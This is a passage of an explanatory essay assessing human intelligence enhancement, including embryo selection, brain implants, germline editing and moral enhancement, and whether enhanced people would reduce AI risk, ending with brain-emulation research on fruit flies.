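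Scores have since improved, but a score can predict well among unrelated people partly because parents who carry certain variants also provide richer homes or better schools. All of a couple's embryos would share that advantage, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. Researchers therefore test scores by comparing siblings, who share parents and mostly share a home, to see whether the one with the higher score does better.

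A company that sells a score for cognitive ability reports that the score explains about 16 per cent of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health database. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the association between score and test result fell from 0.41 to 0.36. This would reduce the expected gain for the best of five embryos from 5.0 to 4.4 points. The company argues that the true gain is larger, because the test has only 13 questions and its large measurement error weakens the observed association. Correcting for this error raises the estimated gain to about 5.6 points. The correction is standard, but its size depends on an estimate of the test's reliability.

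Outsiders can't check the 16 per cent, because the company has kept its method secret. The company found the same pattern among siblings using a score built from public data, although Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop within families in a different sample. The score also works less well outside the mainly European populations it was trained on. In a sample of American children, its association with ability was about a third weaker for African Americans than for European Americans. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts an upper limit of about 6 points on the gain from ten embryos, which is consistent with a gain of 3 to 5 points from five.

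All these figures are predictions, and children selected this way won't be old enough to test as adults for many years. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening of embryos as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes. But companies already sell parents tests meant to identify the more "intelligent" embryos, according to Ishii's *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026).

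### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to record the activity of neurons, and software to turn the recordings into commands for a machine. Some devices can also send signals back into the brain. Most research has focused on people who have lost an ability. In 2024, for example, a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease could speak through a computer that decoded signals from 256 electrodes. The system recognised his words with about 97 per cent accuracy, at about 32 words a minute. This was a great improvement for him, but a healthy person talks several times faster.

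It is much less clear how an implant would make a healthy person more intelligent. Anyone can already consult a computer by reading and typing, so a direct connection would mainly save time. Benson-Tilsen argues that the deeper problem is that nobody knows how to write software whose output would help neurons solve hard problems. He sees more promise in using electrodes to link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, and letting the neurons learn to use the connection. He reasons that long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, so fast communication between regions may matter for thought. That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that adding artificial wiring to a normal adult brain would help.

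Present implants also have far too few connections for this. Benson-Tilsen estimates that they provide fewer than 10,000 and that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Neuralink's device, first implanted in a person in January 2024, uses about a thousand electrodes. Benson-Tilsen says that electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so surgeons could not safely insert a million of the present kind. A link between two people might need a hundredth as many connections, but he doubts that it would greatly improve the kind of thinking he cares about. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023), which reviewed ways of using AI to augment the mind, with and without implants, likewise found "very significant technical hurdles" to real enhancement. No trial has yet produced a figure for implants that can be compared with the estimates for embryo selection.

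### Germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, so that the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. The usual tool is CRISPR, which uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut or alter it. Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has, while selection is limited to the combinations the parents happen to produce.

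The main obstacle to raising intelligence by gene editing is the number of edits needed. Suppose, for illustration, that edits that worked raised IQ by an average of 0.2 points each. Studies of large populations often identify a region of DNA without showing which variant in it makes the difference, so suppose also that half of the edits had no effect. A gain of 15 points would then require 150 edits. If each had a one in a thousand chance of causing serious damage, the chance of serious harm to the child would be about 14 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰). Laboratories would need far more accurate editing, or a way to edit cells in culture and discard the damaged ones before making an embryo.

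Editing genes in an adult's brain cells would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but many of the relevant genes act mainly early in life, and the treatment would not reach every cell. Benson-Tilsen estimates an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, for this method. This is his judgement, since nobody has measured such an effect.

The one widely known attempt to produce gene-edited children aimed at resistance to HIV, not higher intelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural variant that gives resistance, and they may not have reached every cell. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and British law also forbids it. The United States has no outright ban,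 but since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving edited embryos, which prevents lawful clinical work. In 2025, several professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

Investors have nevertheless become interested. Preventive, an American start-up that announced about $30 million of funding in 2025, and Manhattan Genomics, founded the same year, both say they want to prevent inherited disease. Bootstrap Bio is more open about enhancement. Its co-founder Chase Denecke argues in an essay that adults might edit their own brains to become much more intelligent. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page by campaigners who hope that more intelligent people could make AI safe, recommends the essay. These are statements of intent, and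 a company that learned to correct one disease gene safely would still be far from making 150 changes at once.

### Repeated selection and laboratory-made eggs

Embryo selection would be far more powerful if people could repeat it over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Carl Shulman described a way to do this in 2009, now called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would create embryos, choose those with the highest scores and take stem cells from them. It would turn these cells into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process before transferring one embryo from the last round to a womb. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a person takes to mature.

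If every round offered ten embryos and the score explained 15 per cent of the variance, each round would add 6.3 points and five rounds would add almost 32. With Shulman and Bostrom's spread of 7.5 points, five rounds would add 58. Both totals are upper limits, because selection reduces the variation among the embryos and the score would become less accurate as the embryos became less like the people whose data trained it.

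Benson-Tilsen's estimate is larger because he assumes stronger selection. He considers methods that would select chromosomes or cells in culture instead of whole embryos, and calculates that they could raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. He writes that existing scores explain about 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so a third or more of the increase in the score should carry over to IQ, giving a gain of about 50 points. This is less than half of his target of seven standard deviations. To reach the target with the same amount of selection, the score would have to explain about 49 per cent of the variance.

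The calculation also assumes that a relationship found among ordinary people continues to hold far outside the range of anyone who has ever lived. One reason to doubt this is "Algernon's law", which Benson-Tilsen himself discusses. It holds that if a simple change to the brain could raise intelligence without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. A variant that raises IQ may therefore do harm in some other way. He replies that the drawback may no longer matter, as with a brain that needs more food, and that natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation. The company that reported the 16 per cent score looked for such harms in 20 psychological traits in children and found mostly favourable associations. This is reassuring about a gain of 5 points but is little evidence about a gain of 50, because none of the children had a score nearly that extreme.

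Repeated selection of whole embryos depends on *in vitro gametogenesis*, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. An embryo has no eggs or sperm of its own, so without this technique the second round would have to wait until the embryos selected in the first had grown up. The technique could also help with a single round of selection, because clinics could make eggs from skin or blood cells and would no longer be limited to the few they can collect from a woman's ovaries.

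Japanese researchers achieved the whole process in mice in 2016, when they turned skin cells into eggs and obtained healthy pups. In people, the main difficulty is getting the cells into the right *epigenetic* state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA that determines which genes are active. The body erases and rewrites many of these marks while it makes eggs and sperm, and an embryo may not develop properly if the marks are wrong. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck for all strong genetic enhancement. In 2024 a team at Kyoto University reported human cells that had gone through much of the erasure and become early precursors of eggs and sperm, but these could not yet produce an embryo.

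A team at Oregon Health & Science University took a different route in September 2025. They replaced the nucleus of each donated human egg with the nucleus of a skin cell, then induced the egg to discard half of its chromosomes. They made 82 eggs and fertilised them with sperm. About 9 per cent developed for around six days, to the stage at which clinics usually transfer embryos, but these had abnormal chromosomes and could not have become healthy children. Because the method uses up one donated egg for every egg it produces, it would do little to provide the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs, even if the team corrected the chromosomes.

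Shulman and Bostrom concluded in 2014 that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could change this. Progress since then supports both conclusions. Companies now sell embryo selection with a gain of a few IQ points, while larger gains still depend on eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which have not yet produced a healthy human embryo.

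### What could limit uptake

Even strong methods would have little effect if few people were willing or allowed to use them. Stimulants can disturb sleep, raise blood pressure and cause dependence, and most countries restrict them to patients with a prescription. Implants require brain surgery, with a risk of bleeding and infection that a paralysed patient may accept more readily than a healthy scientist. Embryo selection adds little physical risk for a couple who already need IVF, but other couples would have to pay for IVF, go through hormone injections and risk failure for an expected gain of a few IQ points.

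Doctors may also refuse to take part. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready. Live Science (2026) reports that choosing embryos has no agreed standard of accuracy and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertising. A scandal over exaggerated claims could discredit better methods developed later.

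Ishii is more concerned about the children. Parents who have paid for an intelligent child may be disappointed by an ordinary one or treat the child as a product, and selection could add to the stigma of scoring low. He recommends that policymakers consider banning polygenic selection, with a possible later exception for serious adult-onset diseases, which would still leave selection for intelligence banned. He nevertheless expects the use of selection to grow because parents want the traits it offers. Gene editing raises a further objection because the child cannot consent to changes that later generations may inherit.

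Low uptake of embryo selection would limit the rise in a generation's average IQ more than the increase in its number of very able people. Suppose one birth in forty, roughly the present share of American births that follow IVF, came from embryo selection with a gain of 5 IQ points. The generation's average IQ would rise by about an eighth of a point. If the gain shifted the whole distribution equally, the proportion of selected children with an IQ above 145 would almost triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 per cent, and the generation would contain about 5 per cent more people above that level.

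## Judging whether enhanced people would govern AI better

An enhancement method could arrive in time and work well, yet still do harm if people used most of their extra ability to build dangerous AI sooner. No society has ever contained a large group of enhanced people, so nobody can observe what such a group would do. Both sides therefore rely mainly on arguments about how people would use greater intelligence, with some evidence from experiments on cooperation and judgement.

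### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom begins by accepting the main objection, that more able people would speed up "progress toward various forms of machine intelligence, progress on the control problem" and much else. The control problem is how to get a superintelligent system to do what its makers intend. The passage is quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the chapter.

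Bostrom then considers an imaginary device that speeds up everything. It would change nothing important, because the same events would happen in the same order. Enhancement therefore matters only if it speeds up some things more than others. Faster progress would shorten the world's exposure to state risks such as asteroids. The arrival of advanced AI is mainly a step risk, so its date matters less than how competent people are at the time. If the first serious error could be fatal, they can't rely on trial and error. They need foresight, and more intelligent people should have more of it. He infers that enhancement would probably reduce the risk on balance, even if it brought AI sooner.

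*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, says that enhancement's help with the control problem counts in its favour, but that the principle of slowing dangerous technologies counts against it because enhancement is itself a possible route to superintelligence.

Whether enhancement would help depends largely on what preparing for AI involves. Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI would arrive in 20 years, that researchers would need 24 years to learn to control it, and that governments would need 15 years to agree on limits and enforce them. If enhancement made all research one and a half times as fast but didn't speed up negotiations, AI would arrive after about 13 years. Control research would take 16 years, which is still too late, and governments, which would otherwise have had limits in place five years before AI arrived, would now be too late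 as well. If control research instead became twice as fast, because it depends more on difficult ideas than other research does, it would take 12 years and finish in time.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if enhancement helps control research at least as much as it helps research on AI itself, or if it helps the people in charge make much better use of whatever is known when AI arrives. It also requires that greater intelligence improve decisions in governments and companies, where the most capable person often does not make the decision.

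### The case for more intelligence

Benson-Tilsen gives a broader defence in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), whose title abbreviates "human intelligence amplification" and "existential risk". He considers gains of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, available to everyone. He assumes that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone unless researchers first solve *alignment*, the problem of giving AI the goals that people want it to have. A reader who thinks alignment is easy has less reason both to want more people working on it and to fear faster AI research.

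Benson-Tilsen relies partly on the *reversal test*, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check on bias towards the status quo. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present level is best. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and Benson-Tilsen finds it implausible that the present level is ideal. He infers that more intelligence would probably reduce the danger, though he admits this is not a proof.

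There are two reasonable ways to resist the inference. First, laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them even if a different level would be better in the long run. This objection is stronger against a sudden gain of 50 points than against a gain of 5. Second, someone who thinks the world needs more time could accept that a less intelligent population would be safer from AI because it would build AI more slowly.

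Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that reliably helps people. Developers can keep trying to build a powerful AI and learn from each failure, but they may get only one chance to make it safe, so extra intelligence should help most with safety.

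This shows that safety needs more ideas in total, but the next few ideas could still be the ones needed to build dangerous AI. The argument for enhancement is strongest if ordinary researchers can build uncontrolled AI anyway but only people of extraordinary ability could control it. In 2013, one sceptic doubted that control required such ability. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not in a race. If so, having enough time and working on the right questions matter more than higher intelligence.

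Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancing people would weaken the motive for building AI. People hope that AI will cure diseases, extend life and make goods cheap, and they would have less reason to gamble on it if millions of exceptionally able people were already making progress on these things. A richer society might also have more time and money for monitoring research and negotiating treaties. But this would do little to reassure a government or company that mainly fears a rival will build AI first.

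Finally, he expects more intelligent developers to see the danger for themselves. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can know when to worry from the first thousand cases of an epidemic. AI developers with a similar grasp of their own field might stop, and those who continued would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people clearly more able than themselves. Benson-Tilsen accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger seems concrete and close.

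Recent history gives this argument limited support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI carried a risk of extinction, and their companies then built more capable systems. Developers who recognise a danger may continue because they expect others to, or because they trust themselves to be more careful, and greater intelligence would not remove either reason.

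### Where the extra ability would go

Benson-Tilsen collected the opposing arguments himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not believe all of them as stated, but says some give him real pause.

The most direct objection is that enhancement would help theoretical AI research more than most other work. Large companies mainly apply more money and computing power to methods that already work. Other researchers look for new principles but lack difficult ideas, which enhanced people would supply. Theoretical work is also hard to regulate. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for electricity, but a theorist may need only an ordinary computer and some colleagues. The large companies would gain too, because they have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. They might also hurry, for fear that enhanced rivals would overtake or restrain them.

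Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that directs its most able people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and that solving it will take intelligence. He also speculates that gifted children with plenty of gifted friends would be less drawn to projects they can pursue alone, such as some AI research. The first point shows that more intelligence could help solve that problem, but not that people would use it to do so. Until they did, enhanced people would be offered the same salaries and face the same temptations as able people today.

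Regulation seems likely to gain less from enhancement. Campaigners have to explain the danger to many people, politicians have to find time for it among other concerns, and companies lobby against new rules. Most people would not be enhanced, so this process would take about as long as before. The result could be worse than a modest delay if AI researchers became so good at evading the rules that enforcement largely failed, as it has with pirated films and music.

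Supporters can answer that regulation lacks ideas as well as time. As Benson-Tilsen points out, nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to refrain from building dangerous AI for a century. This reply is fair for unsolved problems, such as how to enforce a lasting worldwide ban, but much weaker where officials already know what rule they want and lack the votes to pass it.

Extra talent may also help alignment research less than it helps research on AI capabilities. Capability researchers can try many ideas in parallel, see quickly which ones work, and combine them. According to this argument, alignment researchers learn little from experiments on present systems, because the worst problems will appear only in more powerful ones. They also have to learn the many reasons earlier approaches fail before they can add anything. Benson-Tilsen compares this with P versus NP, an unsolved problem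 in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that whole families of arguments cannot settle the question. On this view, a few extremely able people would help alignment, while a larger number of fairly able people would mostly help capabilities.

A modest enhancement method would produce more fairly able people and more exceptionally able ones. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the proportion of people above 130 would about double, and the proportion above 160 would almost quadruple. The exceptionally able group would grow by a larger proportion, but the fairly able would still be far more numerous. Many alignment researchers would also dispute the premise, since they already run experiments on current models and consider the results useful.

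Enhancement could cause conflict, too. Countries might quarrel over whether to allow it just when they needed to cooperate on AI. People without it might come to doubt that their choices still mattered. The earliest users could be unusually reckless, because more cautious people would wait, and some could become hostile to society if others persecuted them. These dangers are plausible but depend on how quickly enhancement spreads. IVF caused moral alarm in the 1970s and became ordinary medicine over several decades, but a method that produced very large gains in one generation would give people less time to get used to it.

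### Intelligence without judgement

The sceptic of 2013 also expected people to adopt any powerful enhancement method widely, which would speed up economic growth, and he leaned towards the view that slower growth gave the world a better chance of controlling AI. He doubted, too, that rationality and philosophical skill rise predictably with IQ above about 140, so an enhanced population might be better at building things without being better at deciding what to build.

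Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, raised a similar doubt in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, then lowered the figure to between about 6 and 7.5 million after another reader pointed out that the worldwide average he had assumed, 100, was too high. He observed that almost none of these people are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years earlier they might not have heard of it, but he argued that their inaction now suggests that intelligence contributes surprisingly little to *strategic competence*, the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it.

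The observation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on AI risk. Suppose that 1,000 people do this work and that 200 of them have an IQ above 145. Only about one in 35,000 of the 7 million people above that level would be involved, but that would still be about 290 times the rate in the rest of the population. But very intelligent people are probably also overrepresented among those building AI. Nobody has measured whether higher ability changes the balance between the two groups, which an assessor would need to know.

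The reply to Wei Dai was that enhancement would probably still be very valuable, but that influencing other traits, for instance through good parenting, would be valuable too. Benson-Tilsen's arguments against enhancement include the case of a three-year-old who suddenly acquires an adult's strength. The child might do little damage if they also had an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous without it. He worries that a method aimed at IQ could have a similar effect on humanity, because wisdom is harder to measure and therefore harder to increase.

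### What experiments show about judgement and cooperation

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested how far intelligence protects people from errors of judgement in seven studies of university students, reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). Students with higher cognitive ability were no less prone to many well-known biases, including judging an identical choice differently when the wording changed, continuing with a failing project because of what they had already spent, and favouring their own side when evaluating evidence. In a further experiment, more able students did better on some other tasks, such as recognising when a conclusion did not follow from its premises.

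Whether enhanced people would govern AI better depends largely on which errors matter. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of many kinds of rational thinking, and overall scores on it correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, which suggests a closer link than the earlier studies imply. But favouring one's own side is one of the errors that intelligence does least to prevent, and one of the most relevant to AI policy. Developers make this mistake when they overrate the safety of their own company's system, as do officials who see a rival's programme as aggressive and their own as defensive. The experiments used ordinary students and low stakes, so they are weak evidence about people with an IQ of 180.

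The evidence on cooperation is more encouraging. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested volunteers' abstract reasoning and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by cheating but both do better if they cooperate throughout. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over many games cooperation rose to a high level in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

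A simple example shows why foresight is useful in this game. Suppose each player earns 48 points a round if both cooperate and 25 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 50. The cheat gains 2 points at first, but loses 23 points in every later round if the partner then stops cooperating. If the game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, there will be three later rounds on average, so the expected loss is 69 points. Players who work this out and apply their strategy consistently have good reason to cooperate.

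The advantage depended on the rules of the game. Proto and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups when another round was less likely, and the advantage was strong mainly in games where a short-term gain led to a long-term loss. In later experiments with mixed groups, lower-scoring players cooperated more than when they played only with each other, which suggests that a minority of enhanced people might improve the behaviour of others.

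Two governments that can observe each other's AI programmes and expect to deal with each other for decades are in a similar position to these players. If they believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate permanently, their situation is more like the final round, and a more intelligent leader might just see more clearly that cheating pays. States also act through parliaments, ministries and armies, and can misread each other in ways that two students in an experiment cannot. The experiments therefore support enhancement most where other measures have already made it possible to see whether promises are kept and made future dealings likely.

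Evidence from Sweden suggests that enhanced people would not be kept from reaching positions of power, at least in a country like that one. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues compared Swedish politicians with the people they represented, using records that included the tests men took for military service. On average, the politicians scored higher in both cognitive ability and leadership, even after accounting for family background. The study does not show that the higher-scoring politicians made better decisions, and most of them dealt with local services rather than a new and dangerous technology.

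### Whether others could hold enhanced people to account

Some critics think enhanced people would themselves be dangerous. Humans already want power and status, deceive one another, and often behave worse after acquiring wealth or authority. Greater intelligence could make a selfish person more effective without making them kinder. These critics argue that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI, because engineers can copy an AI, pause it, test it repeatedly, inspect some of its internal workings and restore an earlier version, while parents and teachers can do none of this with a child. Designers who changed only the genome would not see the result until the child grew up, and each person would turn out differently. Society could not simply retrain or switch off those who turned out badly.

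Supporters usually assume that enhanced people would have roughly human values because they are human. Critics reply that people learn much of their morality through language and culture, which AI can also learn from, and that values have differed greatly between historical societies. Still, enhanced people would grow up in families, need food and sleep, and depend on others in ways that AI does not. Many would also disagree with one another, and the variation that makes them hard to design would make it hard for them to act as a single group. The critics' objection is weak if enhancement keeps people within the existing human range, but becomes serious if a large population far beyond that range takes over most of the economy and government.

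Even well-meaning officials could become difficult to supervise if other people could not follow their reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to understand the reasons given for a decision, judge an official's record and notice abuses of power. Oversight can still work when the gap in expertise is moderate. Legislators may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, for example, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But if the gap is extreme, all of them can fail together, because each depends on an overseer who can evaluate the decisions independently.

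Rost's argument is about superintelligent AI and applies only partly to enhanced people. A citizen can in principle work through a judge's very long opinion because both have the same kind of brain. This would presumably also hold for a judge with an IQ of 160, although fewer citizens would manage it. Nobody knows whether it would hold for people with an IQ of 205, the level Benson-Tilsen hopes to reach. Enhanced officials could also improve AI oversight by narrowing the gap between AI and the humans supervising it. But citizens might then have to trust a small group to check systems they could not check themselves.

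That arrangement would still need democratic control. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who warned against assuming that expertise makes someone the boss. Enhanced people might give excellent advice on AI without having any greater right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu conclude that people need better motives more urgently than better reasoning. They argue that scientific progress makes it easier for a small group, or eventually one person, to kill enormous numbers of people, and that cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Traditional moral education has improved people much more slowly than science has increased their power. They therefore propose research into *moral enhancement*, biological methods of making people more altruistic and less aggressive. They cite early findings that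 the hormone oxytocin and a common type of antidepressant can increase trust or cooperation. They also say that a safe and effective method should be compulsory.

The journalist Ronald Bailey disputes Persson and Savulescu's account of history in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's website. England's murder rate fell from about 24 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 0.6 in modern times, while science and wealth grew enormously. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and the average number of international wars in progress fell from six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the early 2000s. Violence can therefore decline while intelligence and knowledge rise. But their main worry remains, because a society with very few murderers would still be in danger if one of them could make a devastating weapon.

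Bailey's more damaging criticism is that moral enhancement itself requires major scientific advances, as Persson and Savulescu admit, so the research that would produce it might also produce the dangers it is meant to prevent. The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton observes that Persson and Savulescu's reasoning seems to recommend stopping scientific progress altogether, although they do not go that far. The bioethicist John Harris objects that people who could not choose to do wrong would lose an important freedom.

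Moral enhancement also has practical problems as a way to improve AI governance. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011) that men who had taken oxytocin favoured their own group more. A drug with that effect could make members of one government trust each other more without improving their relations with a rival, and might even worsen those relations. Compulsory treatment would require a powerful state, and the leaders who most needed treatment could exempt themselves. Even *the case for radically enhancing humanity*, an essay that favours considering such ideas, calls the proposals "quite speculative". No treatment yet exists that an assessor could compare with embryo selection or even with stimulant drugs.

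### Wide or restricted access

Supporters could try to avoid some of these problems by offering enhancement only to people who would use it well. If only alignment researchers had access, their work would speed up relative to other AI research. The 2013 sceptic thought such a restriction would be very hard to maintain. He imagined one unusual exception, a powerful treatment with a 10 per cent chance of causing cancer, which perhaps only people devoted to making AI safe would accept.

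Benson-Tilsen rejects restricted access as largely infeasible and ethically suspect. Reprogenetics, which he considers the most promising strong method, is also a way for parents to reduce their children's risk of disease, so the public would have a strong claim to it. He adds that wide access is harder to defend on AI safety grounds, which makes it a stricter test of whether enhancement is worth pursuing. Restriction could also backfire, because a small group might use its advantage to escape regulation, and a government that saw a rival keeping enhancement for itself might try to catch up by hurrying to build AI.

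Wide access to enhancement has a political advantage if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI. It would strengthen the majority that makes the rules as well as the minority that wants to evade them. But the majority has to influence legislators before it can restrain a company, while the minority can begin work without permission.

An enhancement method that is legally open to everyone may still reach only a few people for decades. The first users would probably be rich, comfortable with new technology and concentrated in a few places. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that they would form a close community, share the same mistakes about AI, and persuade a public that trusted them too much because of their intelligence. Publicly funding the method through ordinary clinics could make the first users more varied.

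## Checking whether the earlier technology also speeds up AI

Enhanced people could speed up AI research by working on it. Other technologies can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because they need the same discoveries, equipment, staff or customers as AI. A funder can check each of these for coupling with AI.

*Shared knowledge* matters most when an unfinished version of the technology would already teach AI developers something useful. For *shared components*, meaning the chips, software and laboratory methods that both fields use, the funder can ask whether the new work would make them cheaper or better for AI. To check for *shared talent and money*, the funder can ask where the staff would otherwise work, where they are likely to go next and who else pays them. A successful product may lead to more spending on AI, so to check for *demand created by success*, the funder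 can ask what buyers would want once the technology worked.

The size of the effect matters too. Suppose a grant brings the earlier technology forward by *a* years, and each of those years brings advanced AI forward by *c* years. AI then arrives *a* × *c* years sooner, and the earlier technology gains *a* × (1 − *c*) years on AI. If *a* is 5 and *c* is 0.2, the technology gains four years on AI, but people preparing for AI in other ways have one year less to do so. If *c* is above 1, the grant puts the technology further behind AI. Nobody has measured *c* for whole brain emulation, but the state of the field gives some idea of whether it is large or small.

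### From a brain to a computer model

Researchers would make an emulation by scanning a brain, reconstructing its wiring and simulating its activity. To scan a dead brain in enough detail, they preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. To simulate the brain's activity, programmers give each neuron equations that determine when it fires.

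*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on all of this. The table gives its figures for three species.

| Animal | Extent of map | Neurons | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Whole brain | About 140,000 | 33 person-years |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 | A small fraction of the neurons |
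| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain | About 16,000 | 104 neurons |

The fly map contains over 50 million synapses, and the map of the small piece of mouse brain contains 523 million. AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to make such maps. In 2018, reconstructing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. With better tracing software, people later needed only 19 minutes to check each neuron.

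A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole one could take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human checking alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by someone who spent a year studying the field, now estimates that the whole job would take about five years and cost about $100 million. It attributes the drop to a polymer that swells brain tissue enough for light microscopes to be used, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI tracing tool from Google. These are an enthusiast's projections, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The essay predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within a few decades, though not in the next few years.

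A connectome records which neurons connect, but not how readily each one fires or how chemicals such as dopamine alter the network. Recordings from living animals can fill some of these gaps, but no method has yet captured individual impulses from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect this to be possible in mammals for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which remains an unsolved problem.

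### What researchers have simulated and what they have claimed

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which reproduces a brain's outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. But if it were asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something, whereas an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or lack it.

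In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons from the connectome. The model had no body, its neurons were very simple, and the team adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse. Experiments, mainly on feeding and grooming, agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they tested.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder reported the company's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, the chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly, and the news drew millions of views.

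Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team used only a few of them and chose by hand how their activity would steer the virtual fly. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Vision had little influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacked learning, hunger and hormones. The company acknowledged it had not proved that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

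Researchers at the University of Washington then showed that a lifelike walk can prove little. In *The digital sphinx*, they used a trained network to connect a worm's 302-neuron wiring to a fly's body, and the body walked. Reviewers welcomed the warning, but one pointed out that worm circuits also produce rhythms, which may have helped. Another asked whether shuffled wiring would have worked as well.

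Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, made that comparison with their own fly model, which has 172,433 neurons and no trained parts. The virtual fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in obstacle courses. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number and type for each neuron, it reached only 18 per cent. The real wiring clearly mattered, but its contribution was limited. A hand-written rule used the difference in smell between left and right to choose which way to turn, and the simulated brain determined how strongly the fly approached or avoided the odour. In separate tests, only seven of 15 known pathways fully met the criteria set in advance. An odour also activated 68 per cent of the neurons in one region involved in learning, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly.

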